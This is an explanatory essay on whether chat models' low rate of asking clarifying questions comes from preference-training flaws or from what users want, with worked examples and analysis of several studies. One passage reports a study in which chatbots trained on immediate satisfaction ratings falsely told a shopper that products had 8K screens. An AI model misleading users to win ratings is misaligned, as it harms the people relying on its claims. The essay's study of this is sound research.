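# Is the low clarification rate of chat models a training flaw or a reflection of what users want?

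## The two explanations and what each predicts

Chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often receive requests that leave open what the user wants. They usually pick one reading and answer it, and seldom ask which one the user meant. There are two main explanations. One is that training made the models guess even when asking would serve the user better. The other is that users dislike answering questions and the guess is usually good enough.

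Take the request "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" It is an example in the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave. One Rochester is in New York and another is in Minnesota, so an assistant has several ways to respond:

- a silent guess: it lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and gives no sign that there was a choice to make;
- a stated assumption: it gives the same list and adds that it took the user to mean New York;
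- an answer covering several readings: it gives one list for each city;
- a clarifying question: it asks which Rochester the user means, and waits;
- an answer followed by a question: it lists the New York colleges and then asks whether the user meant the other city.

OpenAI treats the stated assumption as correct here and the bare question as a mistake. For "Who's on the roster of the giants?" the verdict is the reverse. The assistant should ask whether the user means the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants of Japanese baseball, unless earlier conversation shows which team the user follows. The difference is presumably that most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York, while no single team has so strong a claim to the name. (The wording is that of October 2025; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision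 of the document in August 2026.)

Other classifications divide the range differently. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, illustrate theirs with the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?" A direct answer is quick to read but probably useless. A hedge gives a separate verdict for each kind of event, so the user has to find the relevant one in a long text. Asking one to three questions takes the user a little effort and makes a good answer possible. They call asking more than three interrogation, which might produce the best answer but which no sensible user would sit through. Their list also includes refusal. The test in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write it up, has only three categories: the agent asks, states an assumption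 and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised the problem.

A low clarification rate does not necessarily mean that a model often guesses silently at what users want, because the model can also present several readings of a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offers developers an instruction under which the model either asks up to three questions or presents two or three readings with labelled assumptions. The prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) calls for as many as five readings, each with its own answer.

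### What counts as unclear, and what counts as asking

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts such requests by the source of the ambiguity. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of three film versions. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on the country. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" does not specify whether the answer should be a continent, a front or a battle.

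An underspecified request leaves out a detail that the assistant needs to do the task as the user wants. In one example that Herlihy and colleagues took from real chat logs, a user asks for places to park near 72nd Street. They formally define a request as underspecified when it leaves more than one possible user goal. Nearly every request fits that definition, so they also call the missing detail critical if a good answer is hard to give without it, and minor if a good answer is possible anyway. Ambiguous and underspecified requests overlap. The Rochester question, for example, is ambiguous because it leaves out the state.

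Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that ambiguity lets speakers be brief, because a listener can usually infer the rest from context. But a chat model often lacks the context that a colleague or friend would have. People also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Users may therefore be the last to notice that a request is unclear, which would limit how much they could solve the problem by writing better requests.

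The clarification rate is the share of requests, or of conversational turns, in which the assistant asks a clarifying question. Studies count these questions differently. Su and Cardie count every response that contains a clarifying question, even if it also contains an answer. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) separates clarification, which concerns what the other person has just said, from follow-up questions, which seek further information. The paper mentions a test for telling them apart. If putting "O.K." in front of a question sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. "O.K. Do you mean New York?" sounds awkward, but "O.K. Should the card be funny or romantic?" sounds fine, so the second question would count as a follow-up even though it also asks what the user wants. A rate that leaves out such questions will be lower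 than one that includes them.

Failure to notice ambiguity cannot fully explain why models rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie put ambiguous factual questions to ten models, the newest of them from the GPT-4.1 generation, and even the models most inclined to ask did so only about 5% of the time. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so their judgment is poorer than that figure suggests, but the gap between how often they can flag ambiguity and how often they ask about it still needs explaining.

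### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. At this stage, the model continues text instead of answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It adds George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar facts.

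In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of requests with suitable responses, and the model learns to respond in the same form. In preference training, which follows, the model generates two or more responses to the same request, and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the best one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data.

Developers commonly use these data in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would choose. They then adjust the chat model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly on the pairs. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain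 Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement. Both methods make the chat model more likely to produce the kind of response that raters chose and less likely to produce the kind they rejected.

In the standard procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rater reads the conversation so far and ranks candidates for the assistant's next message. These single-turn labels suit complete answers, which the rater can inspect. But the value of a clarifying question depends on how the user would reply and how much better the next response would then be, and the rater has to imagine both.

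Preference training is no longer the only method that shapes a chat model's behavior after its basic training. Lambert also lists supervised fine-tuning and a newer method that rewards the model for answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Any of these stages could in principle make a model prone to guessing.

### Common ground and the cost of interrupting

Research on conversation offers a standard for judging chat models' low clarification rate. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they believe they share. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that adding to common ground takes more than uttering the right sentence. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by showing evidence of understanding. The process ends when both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

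In their example, taken from a recorded conversation, one man asks another how much Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday", which shows that he took the question to be about days. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have noticed the misunderstanding at once, but they would have needed several more turns to clear it up.

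An answer can therefore partly replace a clarifying question if it shows how the question was interpreted. A list of colleges that names New York does this, but a bare name in reply to "Who played Annie?" does not, since a user who has never heard of the actress cannot tell which film the answer concerns. The phrase "for current purposes" also allows a looser standard for idle curiosity than for a medical decision. Shaikh and colleagues applied these ideas to chat models and concluded that the text they generate appears to presume common ground instead of building it. They place the first responsibility on the model, reasoning that only the user knows the task at the start.

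However, asking users what they want can interrupt them unnecessarily. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), the classic treatment of this problem, describes LookOut, a program Horvitz built for Microsoft's email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment. Horvitz argues that a system should choose the option with the highest expected value for the user, and that this calculation must include "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly".

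The principle yields two thresholds. The program should leave the user alone below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds depend on circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should require stronger evidence before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. Under this principle, a program that serves its user well will never ask if questions are annoying enough, because the range between the thresholds disappears.

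A chat model can rarely do nothing, since the user has already asked for something, so it must usually choose between answering and asking a clarifying question. Much like Horvitz's principle, OpenAI's guidance tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience to the user, and to check context, files or the web before asking. On Horvitz's principle, then, a low clarification rate is right only where guesses are reliable or questions are a heavy burden on the user.

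### The explanations and their predictions

The training-flaw explanation is that models rarely ask clarifying questions because they are trained on ratings of single replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about football that GPT-4 and Gemini both answered by assuming one sense of the word, which would frustrate any user who meant the other sport. They speculate that labelling practice is the cause, since raters who see only the next message may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. Herlihy and colleagues formalise a similar conjecture. Let θ be what the user wants, q the request, a a single reply from the assistant and U the value to the user. A good assistant would maximise the expected value of U(θ, q, whole conversation). RLHF as usually practised maximises the expected value of U(θ, q, a), with hired annotators supplying the requests and judgments. Scoring one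 reply at a time undervalues anything whose benefit comes a turn later. Annotators may also guess wrongly what real users want. Both teams offer this as a hypothesis, and one could accept the mathematics and still doubt that the loss is large.

The rival explanation is that rarely asking for clarification roughly matches what users want. People leave details out to save effort, and a question makes them supply those details after all. A question also adds a turn for every user, while a wrong guess adds one only for the users it fails, at least when the error is easy to see and correct. Developers may hold this view too. OpenAI wants the assistant to attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the task is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Some of the low clarification rate may therefore be deliberate, though a developer's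 belief about what users want is not by itself evidence that they want it.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| What one can check | If the low rate is a training flaw | If it reflects what users want |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of preference training on the clarification rate | The rate falls | The rate may fall as well, because raters share the users' tastes |
| What people prefer | Users who live with the outcome favour the model that asks | Users dislike answering and favour the model that gets on with the task |
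| Quality of the guesses | Wrong guesses are common or costly | Guesses are mostly right, and errors are cheap to fix |
| Effect of making models ask more | Users end up better off | Users end up worse off |

The first row is the weakest test. If preference training did not lower the clarification rate, the flaw would have to be elsewhere, and the training-flaw explanation in its usual form would be wrong. But if training did lower the rate, that would be little evidence for either explanation, since accurate labels from people who dislike questions would have the same effect. The last row is the closest to a decisive test, provided that the added questions are sensible. A model that asks about things the user has already said will annoy people whichever explanation is true.

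The two explanations can both be true, because what people prefer when asked can differ from what they prefer once they know the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed such a gap with chatbots that advised shoppers, using a language model to play the shoppers and rate the chatbots. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose over the course of training, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. When the language model saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving its rating, training raised the real value instead.

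These experiments concerned false claims about products, so they bear on clarifying questions only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. When an assistant guesses instead of asking, its answer looks finished, and the user may discover only later that it answered a different request. The same user could honestly report disliking questions and later wish the assistant had asked one. A survey could therefore find that users dislike questions while a comparison of finished work favors asking them, and both could be correct.

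## Measuring how often models ask

Both explanations assume that models seldom ask clarifying questions. But the raw clarification rate cannot show whether a model asks too little. Suppose three assistants each handle 1,000 requests and each ask 50 clarifying questions:

| Assistant | Requests that need a question | Needed questions asked | Needless questions asked | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
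| A | 100 | 45 | 5 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 5 | 45 | 5% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% |

Assistant A misses more than half of the requests that need a question, but it rarely asks an unnecessary one. Assistant B does no better than asking at random, since it questions 5% of the users who need it and 5% of those who do not. Assistant C, whose users write clearer requests, makes no mistakes.

Let p be the share of requests that need a question, h the share of those on which the assistant asks, and f the share of the remaining requests on which it asks anyway. Then:

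raw rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Many combinations of p, h and f give the same raw rate, so researchers have to measure h and f separately. They also need an estimate of p for the users they have in mind.

Measuring f requires clear requests as controls. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, compares fully specified tasks with six kinds of underspecified tasks, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports needless questions for 11 tool-using models. When a task is ambiguous, the agent should ask before it changes any data. On the 156 clear tasks, a question counts as needless if the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended the run by asking it.

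Gemini 3 Flash asked needless questions on 2.6% of the clear tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that works out at 27 tasks, nearly all of the 29 clear tasks it failed. The count is probably too low for some models because it leaves out needless questions asked after the agent has done the work.

The content of a question also matters. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming tasks, compares the number of questions a model asks with the number the task requires, and checks whether they address the key ambiguities. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than most models, but many of them did not address those ambiguities. A researcher who credits any question on an unclear request will therefore overestimate h. Assuming that every ambiguous request needs a question leads to an underestimate, because stating an assumption is sometimes the better response,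 as in the Rochester example.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge which responses contain a clarifying question. When these questions are rare, small errors by the judge can greatly distort the measured rate. If a model asks in 1% of its responses, and the judge catches all of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the measured rate will be about 3%. Researchers should therefore check the judge against human labels, on a sample that includes many responses with and without questions.

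### Ambiguous factual questions

Su and Cardie included clear questions as controls. They drew 1,000 items from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions whose annotators recorded each question's different readings and the answer to each. Of these items, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. AmbigQA also supplied 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each with only one reading.

Six of the ten models came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model responded to the questions once with relevant Wikipedia passages and once without. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A response could contain more than one of these.

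Typically, more than 95% of a model's responses contained an answer, though the share was about 85% for the smaller Qwen model. Refusals were very rare. Without the passages, the OpenAI models asked a clarifying question on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous items. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, 4.9%, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear items, which makes it much like assistant B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, on 2.3% of the ambiguous items and 0.2% of the clear ones.

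Models asked even fewer questions when given the Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question can be answered. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the passages mainly removed needless questions. Its rate fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear items, and from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones. A raw rate would show that it asked less, but not that the drop was larger on clear items.

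These figures are less precise than they look, because Su and Cardie report no human check of the judge and its labels conflict. On ambiguous items without passages, the judge labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labeled as answers with neither a question nor a refusal, but only 91.7% were. Even if every unexplained response contained a question the judge missed, GPT-4.1 would have asked only about 8% of the time. The broad finding therefore holds, but differences of a percentage point or two between models may mean nothing.

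The set-up may also have discouraged clarifying questions. Su and Cardie describe this part of the experiment as asking the model to answer directly, and a model that follows that instruction has less reason to ask. A wrong guess on a trivia question also usually does little harm.

### Do the models know that a question is ambiguous?

Su and Cardie describe the gap between how often models flag ambiguity when told to look for it and how often they ask about it as "knowing but not showing". But a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous items without knowing anything. A better measure of recognition is how much more often a model applies the label to ambiguous items than to clear ones. The figures below, in percent, come from the runs without passages:

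| Model | Calls ambiguous items ambiguous | Calls clear items ambiguous | Difference (points) | Asks on ambiguous items | Asks on clear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 18.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
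| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A perfect judge would show a difference of 100 points, while random guessing would show a difference of zero. The larger Qwen model labelled 69.7% of the ambiguous items correctly, but it can barely distinguish them from unambiguous ones. The best models show a difference of only about 24 points.

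Some of the apparent bias may come from the labels. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has a single reading in light of the passages, and a model without the passages may reasonably see others. Under the instructions, a question also counted as ambiguous if it lacked sufficient context, as many short questions do. Providing the passages only partly solved the problem. GPT-4o then called fewer clear items ambiguous (35.8%) but also recognised fewer of the ambiguous ones (62.4%). Without passages, GPT-4.1 still called 52% of the single-reading rewrites ambiguous, about the same share as for the clear items.

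The phrase "knowing but not showing" describes GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fairly well, because they have some information about ambiguity that rarely shows in their answers. It fits the Qwen models less well because they have little such information.

Asking whenever the model judges a question ambiguous would also be a poor policy. On these 1,000 items, GPT-4.1 would ask about 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests were ambiguous and its judgment were equally good, it would ask about 76 ambiguous requests and 466 clear ones, which is more than most users would tolerate. A stricter threshold might help, but the experiment can't show how much because it recorded only a yes or no from each model.

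### Newer models

These models are old by late 2026, although the Claude results may be from a newer generation than the paper's main text indicates. The main text names Claude 3.5, but an appendix table names Claude 4.5 models. More recent tests have mixed results, partly because they use different tasks and units.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), agents carried out office tasks from a simulated company and could ask for clarification when they chose. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100. GPT-5.2 often asked more than once and asked 89 questions in total, while Claude never asked more than once in a session. These rates are far higher than those for factual questions, but an agent has many chances to ask during a session. If every session has the same number of responses, the share of sessions with a question will always be at least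 as high as the share of responses with one.

Models still ask few questions in other tests. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the programming tasks required. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had asked questions in almost a quarter of the office sessions, was among those that fell well short. When models were allowed to reason at length before responding, they wrote more correct code but asked no more questions.

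*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions to place a piece that they might confuse with another. When models asked a question, they almost always named the piece in doubt. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers could not tell whether these models asked more often when the reference was ambiguous. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to identify the questions, which makes a human check more desirable.

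Models can be trained to ask often, however. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when a question is worthwhile. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3, and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all the instructions, including clear ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

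### Real coding sessions

Test sets show how a model handles requests that researchers chose, but how often it asks clarifying questions in ordinary use also depends on what people request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 public projects. The developers had opted in to a tool that logs their sessions, so they are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

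The figures on clarifying questions cover only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn begins with a user's prompt and ends with the agent's response. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

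The 3% figure is probably too low, because it seems to leave out questions the agent asks in its ordinary text. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification stop with AskUserQuestion, a tool the agent uses to show the user a question and a set of options. The logs contain 8,601 calls to this tool, roughly the number expected at a 3% rate. None of the paper's labelling tasks covers questions in ordinary text, so if Claude Code ends a reply with "Should I keep the old endpoint?", that question probably isn't counted.

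The average also combines tasks with very different rates. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write, restructure or connect code, but in only 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. Many other prompts are for routine tasks, such as saving changes to the project's history, where there may be nothing to ask. The value of p, as defined above, is unknown and probably varies a lot between kinds of prompt.

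A question would not have prevented all of the pushback, so the 3% and 46% figures don't show that Claude Code should have asked about fifteen times as often. Pushback includes reports that the code crashes, which a question about the user's wishes would seldom have prevented. It also includes corrections from users who changed their minds halfway through and could not have given the right answer earlier. In one of the paper's examples, the user points out that the agent overlooked an available data field, which it could have found without asking.

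The labels are also imperfect. The language model that applied them matched human annotators on 79 of 100 prompts when judging whether there was any pushback, and on 67 of 100 when judging which kind. A fairer estimate would count only corrections in which the user supplied a preference that the agent could not have known or looked up, but Baumann and colleagues do not separate these out.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of silent guessing. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it presents a plan before it changes any code. The step that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of tool calls, but it is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. In those cases, the user had seen the plan and stopped the agent before it carried the plan out. The plan served much the same purpose as a stated assumption, so these interruptions are hardly evidence that the agent guessed silently.

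### Why Anthropic found a higher rate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, the reverse of the pattern in SWE-chat. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic presents the rates in a chart, and a software vendor's summary, Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

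Part of the gap comes from comparing different tasks. The 16.4% applies only to the most complex work, while the 3% is an average over everything developers typed. If the vendor's figure is right, the rate on the simplest tasks was below about 8%, which could still be well above 3%.

Anthropic also seems to have counted more kinds of stop. It had Claude read the sessions and classify the reasons why the agent stopped:

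| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About half of the stops involve a choice between approaches or clarification of a vague request, the only two categories that clearly concern what the user wants. A request for a password is necessary, but it is not a clarifying question. A classifier run on whole sessions can also detect questions in ordinary text, which a count of tool calls would miss. This probably explains much of the difference, though neither paper tests it.

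The two datasets also differ in their users and periods. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and SWE-chat's from January to September 2026. A general decline in asking is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Baumann and colleagues found fairly stable rates over their whole period. They call the discrepancy surprising and do not explain it.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it interprets the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the results. Neither dataset records which prompts needed a question, so neither can show whether Claude Code asks too few.

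### How often people ask

One possible standard is what a person would do in the model's place. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), Madge, Purver and Poesio used 100 recorded conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but cannot place blocks. The other, the builder, places them on the architect's instructions. The researchers combined two existing sets of annotations, one marking ambiguous references and the other marking builders' questions.

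The conversations contained 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends, and the human builders asked about none of them at the time. They did ask 182 clarifying questions about the task, typically about which color a block should be or which way a row should run. In another 218 cases the builder sought confirmation, often by placing some blocks and then asking "like that?"

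Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations, cut off at the points of interest. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, asked a relevant question for 5 of the 16 ambiguous references, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 3. Llama 2 did so for none by default and for 1 to 3 when prompted to reason step by step. They conclude that models ask more than people about unclear references and less about the task.

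The first half of that conclusion rests on very few cases and on a prompt that favored the models. It told them that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and it gave them a field in which to write one. No one had given the human builders that order. The second half has a problem of selection. The researchers looked at moments when the human builder had asked something, so the models could at best match the human there. A fair comparison would also include moments when the models asked and the people did not. (In other kinds of conversation, Shaikh and colleagues found that models sought clarification less often than people.)

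The human behavior is still informative. Many of the unclear references did no harm. When an architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters which blocks "that" refers to. But guessing sometimes led to extra work. One architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", and the builder placed them beside the wrong block and had to redo the work. Given the same instruction, a model asked which block the architect meant.

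The builders could risk such guesses because the architect was watching and blocks are easy to move. Guessing first and checking afterwards is sensible under those conditions, which suggests that a low clarification rate is not in itself a defect. But the architect could see the builders' guesses, and the builders often invited correction by asking "like that?", which none of the tested models did. When a chat model silently picks one reading of a factual question, the user is neither shown the guess nor invited to correct it.

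## Whether training lowers the rate

Herlihy and colleagues and Zhang, Knox and Choi conjecture that single-turn labels teach models to guess. With "Who played Annie?" as the request, the proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. A rater compares two replies. One names the actress in the 1982 film, and the other asks which film the user means.
2. The rater sees only that turn. If the user had the 2014 film in mind, the rater never finds out, and never sees the better answer that the question would have led to.
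3. The name looks like a finished answer and the question looks like a delay, so the rater picks the name.
4. The chat model learns from many such choices to presume a reading and answer.

Herlihy and colleagues add that raters' tastes may differ from users'. Raters seem to prefer long replies that cover every possibility, but users have to read through them to find the relevant part. Some raters may pick the reply they think the developer expects.

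The fourth step can turn a mild preference into a very strong habit. Developers often convert choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that a rater picks answer A over question Q depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(Q):

P(A over Q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(Q)))

If 70% of raters pick the answer, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the model it started as. At the best trade-off between the two:

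new odds of A against Q = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(Q)) / β)

Suppose the model asked a question on 10% of such requests before preference training. With β = 1, it would ask on about 4.5% afterwards. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds in favor of answering grow about 4,800-fold, and the model practically never asks. Real training may stop well short of that. Still, three in ten raters may have wanted the question even if the model almost never asks it.

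Reward models also hide disagreement in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. Setting aside slight differences, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In about a fifth of the disagreements that the researchers classified, the two replies reflected different valid readings of an underspecified request. The researchers then trained a reward model on combined scores from 1 to 5. Where raters strongly disagreed, it still favored one reply by an average of 1.34 points, compared with 1.57 points where nobody dissented. A chat model trained on such scores gets little sign that people read the request differently.

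Herlihy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's usual behavior served users well. A classifier labeled more than 23% of 600 real requests critically underspecified, and GPT-4 still answered most of those directly. In a simulated task, a user wanted films that met up to four requirements but revealed only some of them. GPT-4's recommendations met more of the requirements when it asked a few questions first, especially if the user had revealed at most one. The simulated user always answered these questions, though real users may not.

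That experiment cannot identify the cause. Herlihy and colleagues call GPT-4's default behavior its RLHF policy, but they had no version without RLHF to compare it with. When a prompt told the model to ask about important missing details, it asked readily, sometimes posing more than three questions at once. GPT-4 could therefore ask but tended not to by default, and that tendency could have come from any stage of its training.

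### The *Grounding Gaps* experiments

The main evidence on training itself comes from *Grounding Gaps*, whose experiments Shaikh and colleagues ran in 2023. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charity donations. In each conversation, one person acted as the expert (the supporter, teacher or persuader). At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the real conversation so far and a brief instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They then returned to the human transcript for the following turn, so the model's messages never affected the rest of the conversation.

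GPT-4 labelled each message, human or generated, for three "grounding acts": clarifications, follow-up questions, and acknowledgments such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one. That number is only partly about clarification. It equals the mean of three falls that the paper reports, 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgments and 84.8% for clarifications in the English lessons. (The rates in the paper's table imply smaller average falls for follow-ups and acknowledgments, about 48% and 76%.)

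The gap in clarification between people and GPT-3.5 is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, because people rarely clarified either. They did so in 3.8% of turns in the English lessons, 3.1% in emotional support and 0.3% in the charity appeals. GPT-3.5 clarified in 0.6% of turns in the lessons and never in the other two collections.

Shaikh and colleagues suspected training partly because newer chat models asked fewer follow-up questions. In the support conversations, an OpenAI model trained by an older procedure asked them in 29% of its messages, about as often as people, compared with 11 to 12% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Requests for clarification did not show the same decline. All three models asked for clarification in fewer than 0.4% of messages, and GPT-4 did so most often.

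To isolate the effect of training, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the UltraChat dataset, then applied DPO with preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and reran the support conversations with each one. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which here is how much the model and the human supporter agreed on when to use a grounding act, beyond the agreement expected by chance.

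Fine-tuning had no detectable effect on this agreement. During DPO, agreement on clarifications fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two. The correlations for follow-ups and acknowledgments were −0.70 and −0.89. But a model can ask just as often as before and still lose agreement, if it asks at different moments. The rates therefore need a separate look. The table gives both for the support conversations, with agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

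| Writer of the messages | Follow-up questions (% of messages) | Clarifications (% of messages) | Agreement on clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 3.05 | 48.5 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 0.47 | 12.4 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned + DPO | 16.0 | 0.93 | 9.8 |
| Llama, basic training only | 15.6 | 3.01 | 14.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2 | 2.24 | 14.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned + DPO | 11.2 | 2.11 | 5.2 |
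| Llama, fine-tuned + PPO | 12.1 | 2.58 | 6.5 |

Mistral's measured clarification rate doubled under DPO rather than falling, but the two rates correspond to roughly five and ten messages, so the difference may be chance. The agreement figures are equally uncertain. Even the human benchmark of 48.5 comes from a small side study in which pairs of therapists or counselors wrote 100 messages, only four of them clarifications. The ten saved versions come from a single training run, so they are not independent results. The researchers also started DPO from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement. A version chosen for a high score tends to score lower when measured again, which could explain an early drop in agreement, but not a steady decline.

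The Llama models are a useful second case because their preference data came from people. With only basic training, Llama clarified almost exactly as often as the human supporters, though rarely in the same places. Its rate fell most with supervised fine-tuning. DPO then lowered the rate slightly, and PPO (in the last row), an algorithm that developers often use for RLHF, raised it. Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO reduced grounding acts by 7% on average, but that average combines falls in follow-ups and acknowledgments with a 15% rise in clarifications.

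These experiments therefore don't show that preference training makes models clarify less often, though they do show that it made the timing of clarifications less like people's and reduced follow-up questions in all three comparisons. The drop in follow-ups may matter here because the paper's definition of them includes some questions about what the user wants. In emotional support, however, a typical follow-up is "Are you happy about the new position?", which keeps the conversation going but doesn't clarify a request.

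### Do the labels penalise questions?

Shaikh and colleagues also searched the two Mistral datasets for questions in the assistant's replies. In UltraChat, which supplies examples to imitate, only 11.8% of samples contained any question from the assistant. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Given the number of pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

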